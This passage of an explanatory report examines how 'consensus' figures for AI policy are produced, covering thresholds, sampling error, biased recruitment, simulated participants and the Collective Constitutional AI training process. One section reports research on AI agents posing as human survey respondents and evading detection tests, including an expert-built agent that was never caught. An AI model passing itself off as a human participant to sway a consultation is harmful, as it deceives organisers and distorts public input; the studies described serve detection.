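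Rating scales give organisers even more ways to define agreement. Suppose 100 people rate a statement: 30 strongly agree, 35 agree, 20 are neutral, 10 disagree and 5 strongly disagree. Support is 30% if only the top answer counts, 65% if the top two count, and 81% if the organiser also drops the neutral answers. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, describe an experiment that applied a 75% cut-off to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the number of points that counted as agreement also varied.

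The measured level of agreement also depends on which groups are compared and when they are asked. For the AI policies, the lowest support was 72% across the parties but 70% across all the demographic segments. Support was higher after participants had rated the clauses than before.

### Three published figures

Aligned, one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded, is a platform for writing rules for AI models. OpenAI describes it in *democratic-inputs*, a list of those projects, as combining live, large-scale participation with a "community notes" algorithm. Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligned* that tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% "overall support".

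The 80% comes from Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green. In February and March 2025, the county asked residents what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. This exercise was separate from the 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green and much larger. Over 33 days, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, according to Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025). Residents posted 3,940 ideas, and Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, sorted them by topic and measured agreement. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that more than half of the ideas had the agreement of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* gives the number of these ideas as 2,370.

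A dash in this table marks a point that the abstract of the Aligned paper leaves open.

| | AI assistant policies | Aligned | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 72% | 93% | 80% |
| What people judged | Whole policies | A constitution of 30 guidelines | Single ideas |
| What the figure is | The lowest of nine party results | "Overall support" | A cut-off that 60% of the ideas reached |
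| Denominator | Voters in that party, including the unsure | – | People who voted on that idea |
| Votes | Cast | – | Cast |
| What came before the vote | An introduction and arguments on both sides | – | Other residents' ideas |
| New voters for the final figure | Yes | – | No |

If the 93% is the share of participants who approved the Aligned constitution as a whole, it should be compared with the AI policies' overall support of 75–81%, not with the 72%. If it is instead the average support for the 30 guidelines, each participant withheld support from about two of them on average (30 × 0.07 = 2.1), and perhaps nobody supported all 30. These two measures can differ considerably. Some single clauses in the AI policies had over 90% support, but no whole policy had more than 81%.

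The average Bowling Green idea received about 263 votes, so only about 3% of participants voted on it. Gizmodo therefore overstates the result when it describes the 2,370 ideas as ones that at least 80% of respondents could agree on. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can calculate support by party to compare with the 72%.

A cut-off that 60% of the ideas reach is not much help in setting priorities either. Residents could agree with as many ideas as they liked without considering the cost. Popular ideas included providing more specialist health care, so that patients need not drive to Nashville, and using existing commercial space more fully before putting up new buildings. The results have still had some practical use. Doug Gorman, the county's judge executive, said riverfront redevelopment had emerged as a clear priority, and the county asked the federal government for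 funding on that basis.

The figure of about 80% that OpenAI reported in August 2025 measures how often people's judgements of AI answers matched the company's own rules, the Model Spec, so it is not a level of public support.

### Sampling error

A survey of 1,000 people gives only an estimate of what a whole population thinks. If researchers choose *n* people at random and a share *p* of the population agrees, the measured share will fall within this distance of *p* about 95% of the time:

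margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When measured support is 72%, the margin of error is 8.8 points for a segment of 100 people and 2.8 points for a sample of 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Republicans made up about a quarter of the participants in the AI policy project, so a final vote of 1,000 people would include about 250 of them, for a margin of 5.6 points. Their true support for the vaccine policy, measured at 72%, could therefore be anywhere from 66% to 78%.

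The margin of error is smaller for very popular statements. *Chain of Alignment* reports a two-point margin at 96% agreement, which would take about 370 people. The same margin at 72% would take about 1,900.

A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's result, because both results contain sampling error. For two groups of 250 with support near 75%, the margin on the gap is about 7.6 points, so the six-point gap between Democrats and Independents on medical advice could easily be due to chance. The ten-point gap between men and women is harder to attribute to chance, because the margin is only 5.4 points with about 500 people in each group.

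Lowest-group support also tends to understate true support because of chance variation in the samples. Suppose true support is 78% in each of 20 separate segments, with 100 respondents per segment. The measured results will vary with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The lowest of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations below the true value, so the organiser should expect a lowest-group figure near 70% even though true support is the same in every group.

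The size of this effect depends on how many segments the organiser checks and how large they are. The expected minimum is about 74.5% with either three segments of 100 people or 20 segments of 500. Konya and colleagues checked 19 segments, many of them larger than 100. Their segments also overlap, since one person can be a woman, a Democrat and a graduate, so support levels in different segments tend to rise and fall together. The larger segments and the overlap make the effect smaller than in the example, but some of the gap between 75% overall support for the medical policy and 70% in its lowest segments may still be due to chance. A project that checks only three parties will tend to report a higher minimum than one that checks 19 segments, even if the two publics have identical opinions.

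### Why the best of many statements looks too good

When the most popular statement is chosen from many, its measured support tends to be higher than its true support. Suppose 100 statements each have true support of 70%, and 100 people vote on each one. The top statement will show about 81% support on average, purely because of which people happened to vote on it.

Real statements do differ, so a high score usually reflects some real popularity as well as luck. A standard formula separates the two roughly:

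expected support among new voters = *m* + (*x* − *m*) × *T*²/(*T*² + *E*²)

Here *x* is the statement's measured support, *m* is the average across all statements, *T* is the standard deviation of their true support, and *E* is the standard deviation of the sampling error. Suppose *m* is 70% and *T* is 10 points. If 100 people vote on a statement and all agree, *E* is 4.6 points, and about 95% of new voters should agree. If only ten people vote and all agree, *E* is 14.5 points, and only about 80% of new voters should agree.

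In a Polis exercise in Akron, Ohio, participants cast more than 17,000 votes on more than 270 ideas, an average of about 63 votes per idea. Signal Akron's *What would help people in greater Akron to have a better life* lists four statements with at least 90% agreement. With 63 votes, an idea with true support of 85% has about a one-in-seven chance of reaching 90%. All four statements may have true support that high, but with more than 270 ideas, some could easily reach 90% by chance.

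Asking new people removes this bias, because the luck that put a statement at the top came from who happened to vote on it. New voters bring their own sampling error, but it is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. Konya and colleagues, for example, put their finished policies to another 1,000 people. An organiser who cannot recruit a new sample could split the existing voters at random, choose statements with one half and report the support in the other. Either way, the organiser has to publish the results for every statement tested, because testing ten finalists and announcing only the best would bring the bias back.

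### Fourteen points of consensus in Oxford

The Oxford conversation had too few votes to support many conclusions about its groups. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026), a web page built from the conversation's exported data, lists 62 participants, three groups and 671 votes on 20 statements. Divided evenly, that would be about 11 votes per statement per group, but 17 participants belonged to no group, and the seven people in the smallest group cast 85 votes, or about four per statement.

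Civic AI Conference gives slightly lower totals of 61 participants and 551 votes. It reports broad consensus across all three groups on 14 of the 20 statements, with overall support of 74% to 97%, and reports that Polis flagged five of those statements as statistically significant.

It is not clear what "significant" means here. All 14 statements have support reliably above one half, so that test would not explain why only five were flagged. Even the least popular, which calls for a UK body with the power to shut down harmful AI systems, had 26 agree votes out of 35. If only half of a wider population agreed, a result at least that high would occur about three times in 1,000. The five flagged statements are not the most popular five either, since they include one with 87% support, about paying artists and writers for training data, but leave out two with 90%.

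Support within each group is much less certain than support overall. If a group is evenly split, four randomly chosen members will all vote agree one time in 16 (6.25%), so no result based on four votes can meet the usual 5% standard of significance. Eleven agree votes out of 11 would meet it easily, but would still be compatible with true support as low as 72% among similar people.

The groups also changed between the two analyses. One statement was that families caring for someone with a serious illness should be offered AI tools even if the tools are imperfect. Overall support was 49% in one analysis and 51% in the other, but support in the smallest group was 0% in one and 100% in the other, so the two analyses had evidently put different people in that group. Comparing groups is also somewhat circular, because Polis sorts people into groups using the same votes that are then compared,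 and the sorting creates some of the difference.

With so few votes, raising the threshold slightly sharply reduces the number of statements that meet it. In *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, 11 of the 14 statements have at least 75% support in every group, but only four have at least 80%.

### Thresholds in Delphi studies

Health researchers have long defined consensus by a percentage. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies from many fields and found a median consensus threshold of 75%. Of the 98 studies that set out to assess consensus, only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance.

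The cut-off for consensus still varies between studies. Among the 287 health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 87 used 70%, 49 used 75% and 67 used 80%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (2020) mentions a review in which the cut-offs ranged from 20% to 100%. So 72% is close to common practice, but that practice is only a convention and is no reason to prefer 72% to 78%. The convention also comes from expert panels, which their organisers do not claim are representative of a wider population.

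When a small panel uses a percentage threshold, an item's result can change because members leave, even if nobody changes their mind. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* reports a study that used a 70% threshold, with 16 experts in the first round and 11 in the second. An item needed 12 supporters (75%) in the first round, since 11 would be only 69%, and eight in the second. If 11 experts supported an item in the first round and five opposed it, it would fail by one vote. If three supporters and two opponents then left, it would pass in the second round with eight votes out of 11.

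Some researchers also limit opposition. In *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan*, an item passed only if more than 80% of the panel agreed with it and fewer than 10% strongly disagreed. An item that 85% support and 15% strongly oppose would therefore fail. Such a limit seems useful for public consultations, where the strength of a minority's objection often matters, but Polis votes do not record how strongly people feel.

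Announcing a threshold, or the current level of agreement, may also influence people's answers. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view if told that agreement was above 75%. Agreement levels measured after such feedback may partly reflect people's willingness to join a majority.

### The 64% rule

Economic theory offers a more principled threshold. The median voter's favourite is guaranteed to beat every alternative when opinions fall along a single line, but not when people disagree about two issues at once, such as taxes and immigration. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, note that without some restriction on preferences, votes can cycle under any rule short of unanimity.

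Caplin and Nalebuff show that a 64% majority rule avoids voting cycles if opinions are similar enough. Their later paper, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), gives conditions under which no rival can win 64% of the votes against the mean voter's favourite position. Roughly, each person must like options less the further they are from that person's ideal. The ideals must also be spread across the population in a single broad mass, not several separate camps.

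To see where such a limit comes from, suppose voters are spread evenly over a triangular map of opinion and the current policy sits at its centre of gravity. A rival policy wins the voters who are closer to it, all of whom lie on one side of a straight line. Any straight line through the centre of gravity leaves at most 5/9 of the triangle on one side, so no rival can win more than 56%. Adding dimensions and allowing voters to bunch together raises the limit, but under Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions it never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%, which is rounded up to 64%.

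The assumption about the spread of opinion does not hold for many of the populations that consensus-finding methods are meant for. Suppose voters form three camps of equal size, each clustered tightly at one corner of an equilateral triangle. The mean position is at the centre, but a policy halfway between any two corners is closer to those two camps than the centre is, so it beats the mean position with 67% of the vote. Under a 64% rule, two camps could therefore overturn this compromise at the third camp's expense.

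The theorem concerns whether a rival could replace an established policy in a head-to-head vote. Most published figures instead measure approval of a single statement, and a 72% approval rating does not show how that statement would do against an alternative.

### Keeping accepted statements consistent

Another reason to require more than a bare majority is that a group can otherwise accept statements that contradict each other. Suppose a town votes on three statements: fund the clinic this year, fund the library this year, and fund no more than one of the two. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. If a different third of the voters agrees with each pair, every statement has two-thirds support. Even a two-thirds rule then accepts all three, so the town adopts a contradiction although every voter was consistent.

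Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*, work out what thresholds prevent this. In the simplest case, *k* statements cannot all be true together, and every voter is consistent. A threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* then stops all *k* from passing:

1. Each voter agrees with at most *k* − 1 of the statements, so the *k* levels of support add up to at most *k* − 1.
2. If every level were above (*k* − 1)/*k*, they would add up to more than *k* − 1, which is impossible.

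A 72% threshold prevents a contradiction among three statements, where the limit is 66.7%, but not among four, where it is 75%. The town could add a road to its list and vote on four statements: fund the clinic, fund the library, fund the road, and fund no more than two of the three. If a different quarter of the voters rejects each statement, all four have 75% support and pass.

The same proof works when thresholds differ, as long as they add up to more than *k* − 1. For example, three contradictory statements could have thresholds of 60%, 70% and 75%, because these add up to 205%, which is more than 200%. An organiser could therefore lower the threshold for one statement by raising the thresholds for the others.

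The least popular clause in the AI policies had 63% agreement. A threshold at that level rules out contradictions between two clauses, but not those that arise only when three or more are combined. The organisers chose the clauses partly for coherence, which probably protects a list of about a dozen better than any threshold would. A list of 30 guidelines, like Aligned's, would need a threshold above 96.7% to rule out every possible contradiction.

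The guarantee also depends on how the organiser counts passes. Suppose each voter in the first example agrees with two statements and passes on the third instead of rejecting it. If the organiser leaves passes out of the denominator, all three contradictory statements have 100% support and meet any threshold.

A further condition is that the same people vote on all the statements. In Bowling Green, the average participant voted on about 131 of the 3,940 ideas, so two incompatible ideas could each reach 80% agreement with largely different voters. Even if everyone had voted on everything, an 80% cut-off would only exclude contradictions among up to four ideas, and budget conflicts usually involve many more. A county may be able to afford any four of the 2,370 popular ideas but not all of them, and residents who also want low taxes can each reject a few projects without contradicting themselves.

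## Who took part and whom the results represent

The margin-of-error formula assumes that researchers choose participants at random from the population they want to describe, which few consensus projects do. Asking more people shrinks the margin but doesn't correct a biased sample.

### Three ways to recruit

An open invitation lets anyone take part, as in the consultations on Uber in Taiwan and on the future of Bowling Green. It is cheap and suits gathering ideas, but people with a stake in the issue have the most reason to take part, and an interest group can send its members. If organisers store no demographic data, as in Bowling Green, they can't estimate the resulting bias.

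For a quota panel, a survey company recruits from a pool of paid volunteers until the sample has the target numbers of, for example, women and people over 55. Konya and colleagues recruited participants this way for the AI policies and paid them $12–15 an hour. Quotas control only the chosen traits, and the sample still includes only people who signed up to answer online surveys for money.

Random selection starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports that the research organisation NORC sampled home addresses for America in One Room. The remaining bias comes from who accepts, since people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may think differently from those who aren't. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) cites research that found little systematic relationship between response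 rates and this kind of bias, so a low response rate does not show how serious the bias is.

### How one sample differed from the public

Konya and colleagues compared the participants in their three AI policy projects with the US census and with polls by Gallup and Pew:

| | Benchmark | AI policy samples |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58% | 66–67% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 7% |
| No religion | 24% | 39–41% |
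| High school as highest level of education | 28% | 49–52% |
| Democrat | 31% | 35% |
| Republican | 25% | 26–28% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 10% | 30–31% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 24–26% |

The samples' party balance was close to what was expected, but their share of AI enthusiasts was three times the expected share. Quotas can set how many Republican women take part but not which ones, and people who join an online panel may like technology more than those who don't.

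This skew matters because enthusiasts were much more likely to support the policies. On medical advice, support was 87% among people more excited than concerned, 78% among those who felt both equally, and 54% among those more concerned. Reweighting estimates what a balanced sample would have said by keeping these three levels of support and replacing the sample's shares with Pew's:

- With the sample's shares, support is 0.31 × 87 + 0.43 × 78 + 0.26 × 54, or about 75%.
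- With Pew's shares, it is (0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54)/0.98, or about 66%. The division is needed because Pew's three shares add up to 98%.

Konya and colleagues say that true support could be as much as 10 points lower in this case, the most skewed of the three. They may have reached that number by leaving out the division, which gives 65%. If 66% is right, the claim of at least 72% support in every party is false for medical advice, because three parties at 72% or more can't average 66%.

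Konya and colleagues list three assumptions behind the estimate: Pew's figures are accurate, attitudes had not changed since Pew's survey, and enthusiasm for AI is the only skew worth correcting. The third is doubtful, because non-religious people and people with no more than a high school education were over-represented and were less supportive of the medical policy than other participants. Correcting for either trait alone would raise estimated support by one or two points. Reweighting also assumes that AI sceptics who join a survey website think like those who would never join one.

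Reweighting also reduces precision, because it makes a few people's answers count for more. The design effect, which measures this loss, is the sum of *q*²/*p* over all the groups, where *q* is a group's share of the population and *p* its share of the sample. It is 1.43 for the three attitudes to AI, so 1,000 reweighted answers are about as precise as 700 from a balanced sample.

### Who could not take part

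*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. The 1,002 participants matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. Screening questions can also exclude people before any quota applies.

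Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had read news about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and the results describe adults who already knew something about the subject.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Participants could explain their choices in their native language but had to read English, which probably favoured more educated people in countries such as Japan and Chile. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. OpenAI acknowledges that its entry criteria introduced selection bias.

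Most of the ten teams that OpenAI funded had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited internet access, and participants could still be at a disadvantage after joining. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions online and in person, but OpenAI reported that the discussions were hard to transcribe because speech recognition tools such as Whisper performed poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Konya and colleagues suggest voice calls as a way to include people who are less comfortable with technology. For speakers of these three Philippine languages, calls would help only if someone transcribed them by hand or the software improved.

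### Dissent hidden in a combination

Even a perfectly balanced sample can conceal a group that objects. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a policy:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 340 of 400 agree (85%) | 20 of 100 agree (20%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| 45 and over | 85 of 100 agree (85%) | 340 of 400 agree (85%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| All ages | 425 of 500 (85%) | 360 of 500 (72%) | 785 of 1,000 (78.5%) |

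An organiser could truthfully report at least 72% support in each party and each age group, although four in five younger Republicans did not support the policy. This is possible because younger Republicans make up only a fifth of their party and a fifth of their age group.

Reporting results for combinations of traits would address this, but the groups soon become too small. Konya and colleagues divided people by six traits, one at a time, and kept at least 100 participants in every segment. Combining all six would produce 810 segments for about 1,000 voters. Even combining just age and party would leave only about 30 Republicans aged 18 to 24, assuming young people were as likely as others to be Republican, and the margin of error would be 16 points. Organisers can still check the few combinations where they have reason to expect dissent, if they recruit enough people in each.

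### From one country to the world

Combinations are an even bigger problem for global surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds of its Global Dialogues, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield and Konya tested how well the samples match the world's population. Their index is 1 − ½ × Σ|*p* − *q*|, where *p* and *q* are the same shares as in the design effect. A score of 0.7 means 30% of the sample would have to move to a different group to match the population.

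Averaged over the seven rounds, the samples scored 0.99 for representativeness by gender, 0.83 by continent and 0.60 by country, but only 0.34 by combinations of country, gender and age. Even an ideally chosen sample of 1,000 would reach only 0.79 on that last measure. After reweighting for these combinations, a typical round of about 1,000 people has an effective sample size of only 189, which raises the margin of error on a result near 58% from three points to about seven. Online recruitment also missed many rural people, and reweighting can't make up for a group with nobody in the sample.

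The World Values Survey, which interviews randomly sampled people, has the opposite weakness. It averages about 57,600 people per wave, an effective sample of almost 5,700 after reweighting, but covers fewer countries and scores only 0.20 on the same combinations.

The Global Dialogues results are therefore more useful for comparing answers from the same people than for estimating how common something is worldwide. About 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. A gap that large probably isn't only due to who took part, even if both percentages would change in a better sample. The results can't establish the headline claim that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, because the panel was online and many people in the world are offline.

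The surveys are also too small to show whether individual countries agree. A round has about 18 people per country on average, so most people in a country could easily object to something a global majority supports without the survey showing it.

A large survey in one country has the opposite problem, because it provides little evidence about other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents Ipsos polls from 30 countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks became more common in many of them, but to varying degrees. Americans' support for the medical policy depended heavily on their enthusiasm for AI, so countries with different attitudes might well vote differently on the same text.

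Even the same vote could mean different things in different countries. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most and their rival's least. One clause in the American medical policy requires assistants to give emergency treatment instructions approved by "public health authorities". Both publics might accept that wording but disagree once someone has to decide whose authorities it means.

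### Fake and automated participants

Organisers who pay people to take part online also need to know that the participants are human. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven platforms. It looked for signs of AI agents, such as unnaturally even typing or responses to invisible instructions that only a machine would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five best tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that used Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Of the people who took the survey in person, 2.4% also failed, so Prolific may have had few or no AI agents.

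A study funded by Prolific found even less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that under 1% of responses from 12 companies appeared to contain AI-written text, compared with 16% from MTurk. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could pass as survey respondents, objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool. Both studies found that MTurk was much worse than Prolific.

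Fake respondents could have a small or very large effect on a consensus figure. If 6% of respondents were fake and all of those voted "agree", measured support of 72% would mean 70% support among real respondents. If 41% were fake, it would mean 53%.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never caught it, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, so they conclude that such agents aren't worth running for the money. Someone who wants to influence the result might still pay for them, because 100 fake votes at that price would cost only $623. Identity checks make this harder on platforms like Prolific, but a consultation open to anyone may have none.

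Real participants can also get a chatbot to write their answers. In one pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Chatbot use is a particular concern for collective dialogues, which build policies from people's written answers. If many participants consult the same model, the views in its output could look like common ground.

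### Simulated participants

Some researchers deliberately replace participants with language models. In silicon sampling, they give a model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to work by Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys. Bisbee and colleagues later found that simulated answers can misrepresent differences between groups, which a consensus project needs to measure.

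*Beyond Majority*, a 2026 thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used simulated groups to improve a policy's wording. Language models with profiles based on survey data predicted how different groups would respond, and the system searched for rewrites that would raise agreement and narrow the gaps between groups without changing the policy's intent. The chosen rewrite did better with the simulated public, but the simulation's predictions for the original wording matched real opinion poorly. In a separate survey of real people, 58.1% agreed with a proposition, but the survey didn't include the original wording for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the rewrite helped. The thesis treats the simulation as a way to screen drafts, not to forecast public opinion.

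A simulated sample can also match the real totals on every question even if its simulated people combine opinions in ways that real people don't. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated answers to 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They divided the distance between real people and their closest simulated match by the distance between real people and their closest real match. A ratio of 1 would mean the simulated sample was as good as another sample of real people.

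In the main test, where lower scores are better, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude method that drew each answer independently from the real totals scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. A standard statistical model that included connections between questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both statistical methods had an advantage because they used the real answers that the language models had to predict. Stronger language models and longer prompts narrowed the gap, but no version beat the standard statistical model. Such errors would distort any opinion groups that Polis formed from simulated votes.

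Simulated people seem to err in different directions depending on whether they talk to one another. When they answer surveys alone, they exaggerate the gap between parties and understate the variety within each one, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). An organiser who relied on them could miss common ground between the parties and dissenters within them. In discussions, however, model agents tend towards consensus, and *More Is Not More* (2026) cites evidence that just seeing one another's answers makes their opinions less diverse.

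Wali and Tayyab tested whether language models can simulate a change of mind. They gave five models the profiles of participants in America in One Room and asked the same questions before and after a balanced policy briefing. Hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale among the real participants. It fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points with three models, barely changed with DeepSeek V3, and rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1.

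That comparison is not entirely fair, because the real participants spent a weekend in discussion and the simulated ones only read a text. Briefing materials alone seem to change real people's opinions very little, so DeepSeek's result might be realistic for people who only read the materials. More worryingly, hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash after they received articles on subjects such as gardening and the history of pasta. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but an organiser would have to test them against real people to find out.

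### Agents that speak for real people

A model can also represent a real person after interviewing them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) call these models pluralistic agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each agent argues for its interviewee's views in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafts the policy.

Anthis and colleagues first developed the system with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, every group reached agreement as early as possible. They therefore switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another. With a fixed budget, Bowling Green's residents would also have had to set priorities.

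In a later experiment, 746 real people tried three ways of setting a budget: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, or telling a single model what they wanted. In all three, the other people represented were simulated. Most participants preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred sending an agent to using the single model. On average, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

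However, agents could make participation less equal. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, people had more influence on the final budget if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Of the five models used, agents running on Claude Opus 5 won the most for the people they represented, and agents running on Mistral Large won the least.

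## Turning public agreement into rules for AI models

Public support for a statement affects an AI model only once a developer trains the model to follow it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used votes from about 1,000 Americans to train a model, a method they call Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI has since used public input to revise its written rules for models. In both cases, staff made many decisions in turning the public's answers into a trained model or revised rules.

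### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Huang and colleagues report that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project, the sole moderator, removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

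Some of these rejections were debatable. Moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. That reason is out of date, since OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec (2025), cover models with tools that can send emails.

Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, which had 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid participants. Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies together the estimated agreement in each group. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so fewer than half of the statements passed.

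A statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85% in each, because 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.7225. A statement with unanimous support in one group needed 72.3% in the other. The 72% figure for Konya and colleagues' policies is one party's level of support, and its similarity to these numbers is a coincidence.

The researchers arrived at the cut-off of 0.723 by matching the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not by deciding what level of agreement was suitable. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then worked down the ranked list of public statements until they had 95 ideas there too. They expected training to go more smoothly with a constitution of similar length. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 60 ideas, the same votes would have produced a stricter cut-off.

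Chance probably determined whether some statements near the cutoff passed. Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 statements that remained, each would have received about 139 votes on average, with about 49 from the smaller group. With 49 voters, 85% support has a margin of error of ten percentage points.

Three people then merged statements that made the same point. For example, three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. Merging stopped an idea from counting several times in training just because several people had submitted it. But repetition can also show what people care about, and Huang and colleagues say they are not sure they made the right choice. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of "harmless".

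The last step was to reword the statements as instructions for choosing between two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The rewording sometimes changed the meaning. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which is a flat prohibition. The corresponding principle in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) is to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which is a comparison based on how users are likely to see the responses.

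### The conflicts that dropped out

Two of the excluded statements contradicted each other. One was that an AI should put the collective or common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two opinion groups.

The finished constitution still includes both values, with one principle favouring responses that encourage the common good and another favouring those that respect human autonomy. Participants agreed that each was desirable but not on which should come first, and the selection rule kept only what they agreed on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

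Other principles can also conflict. One favours responses that go along with a user's questions "without filter", while another rules out advice on how to break the law. A few are too vague to help much in choosing between responses, such as the principle of choosing the one with "the most good qualities".

Some statements, including "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people in either group liked them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is right in the sense that someone who voted against a successful principle would still get a model trained to follow it, although the cut-off was far higher than a bare majority in each group.

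### What changed in the trained model

In constitutional training, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model that scores responses, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Huang and colleagues trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds.

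About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what a model should avoid.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
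| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two ratings are Elo scores, based on people's choices between models in conversation. A 22-point gap is small, since raters would choose the higher-scoring model only about 53% of the time. Anthropic's blog post on the experiment reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but the later paper calls the gap "only just statistically significant". The paper's table also labels this score "harmfulness", though the text treats it as harmlessness.

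The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested this with questions that give too little information to answer, to see whether a model relies on stereotypes. The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. Its principle about disability may explain part of this, as might a greater tendency to decline to answer, which is often the right response when information is missing. Because the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, it is hard to know how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

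Training did not change either model's political leaning much. Both answered opinion polls slightly more like liberals than conservatives. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the principles on impartiality.

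None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. In a few examples, its behaviour fitted the principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples do not show how common such differences were. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. It also cited earlier work in which specific principles steered the details of a model's behaviour better than general ones did, and many of the public's principles are very general.

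Besides the screening of participants, the moderation, the cut-off, the merging and the rewording, Huang and colleagues disclose other decisions that could have affected the result:

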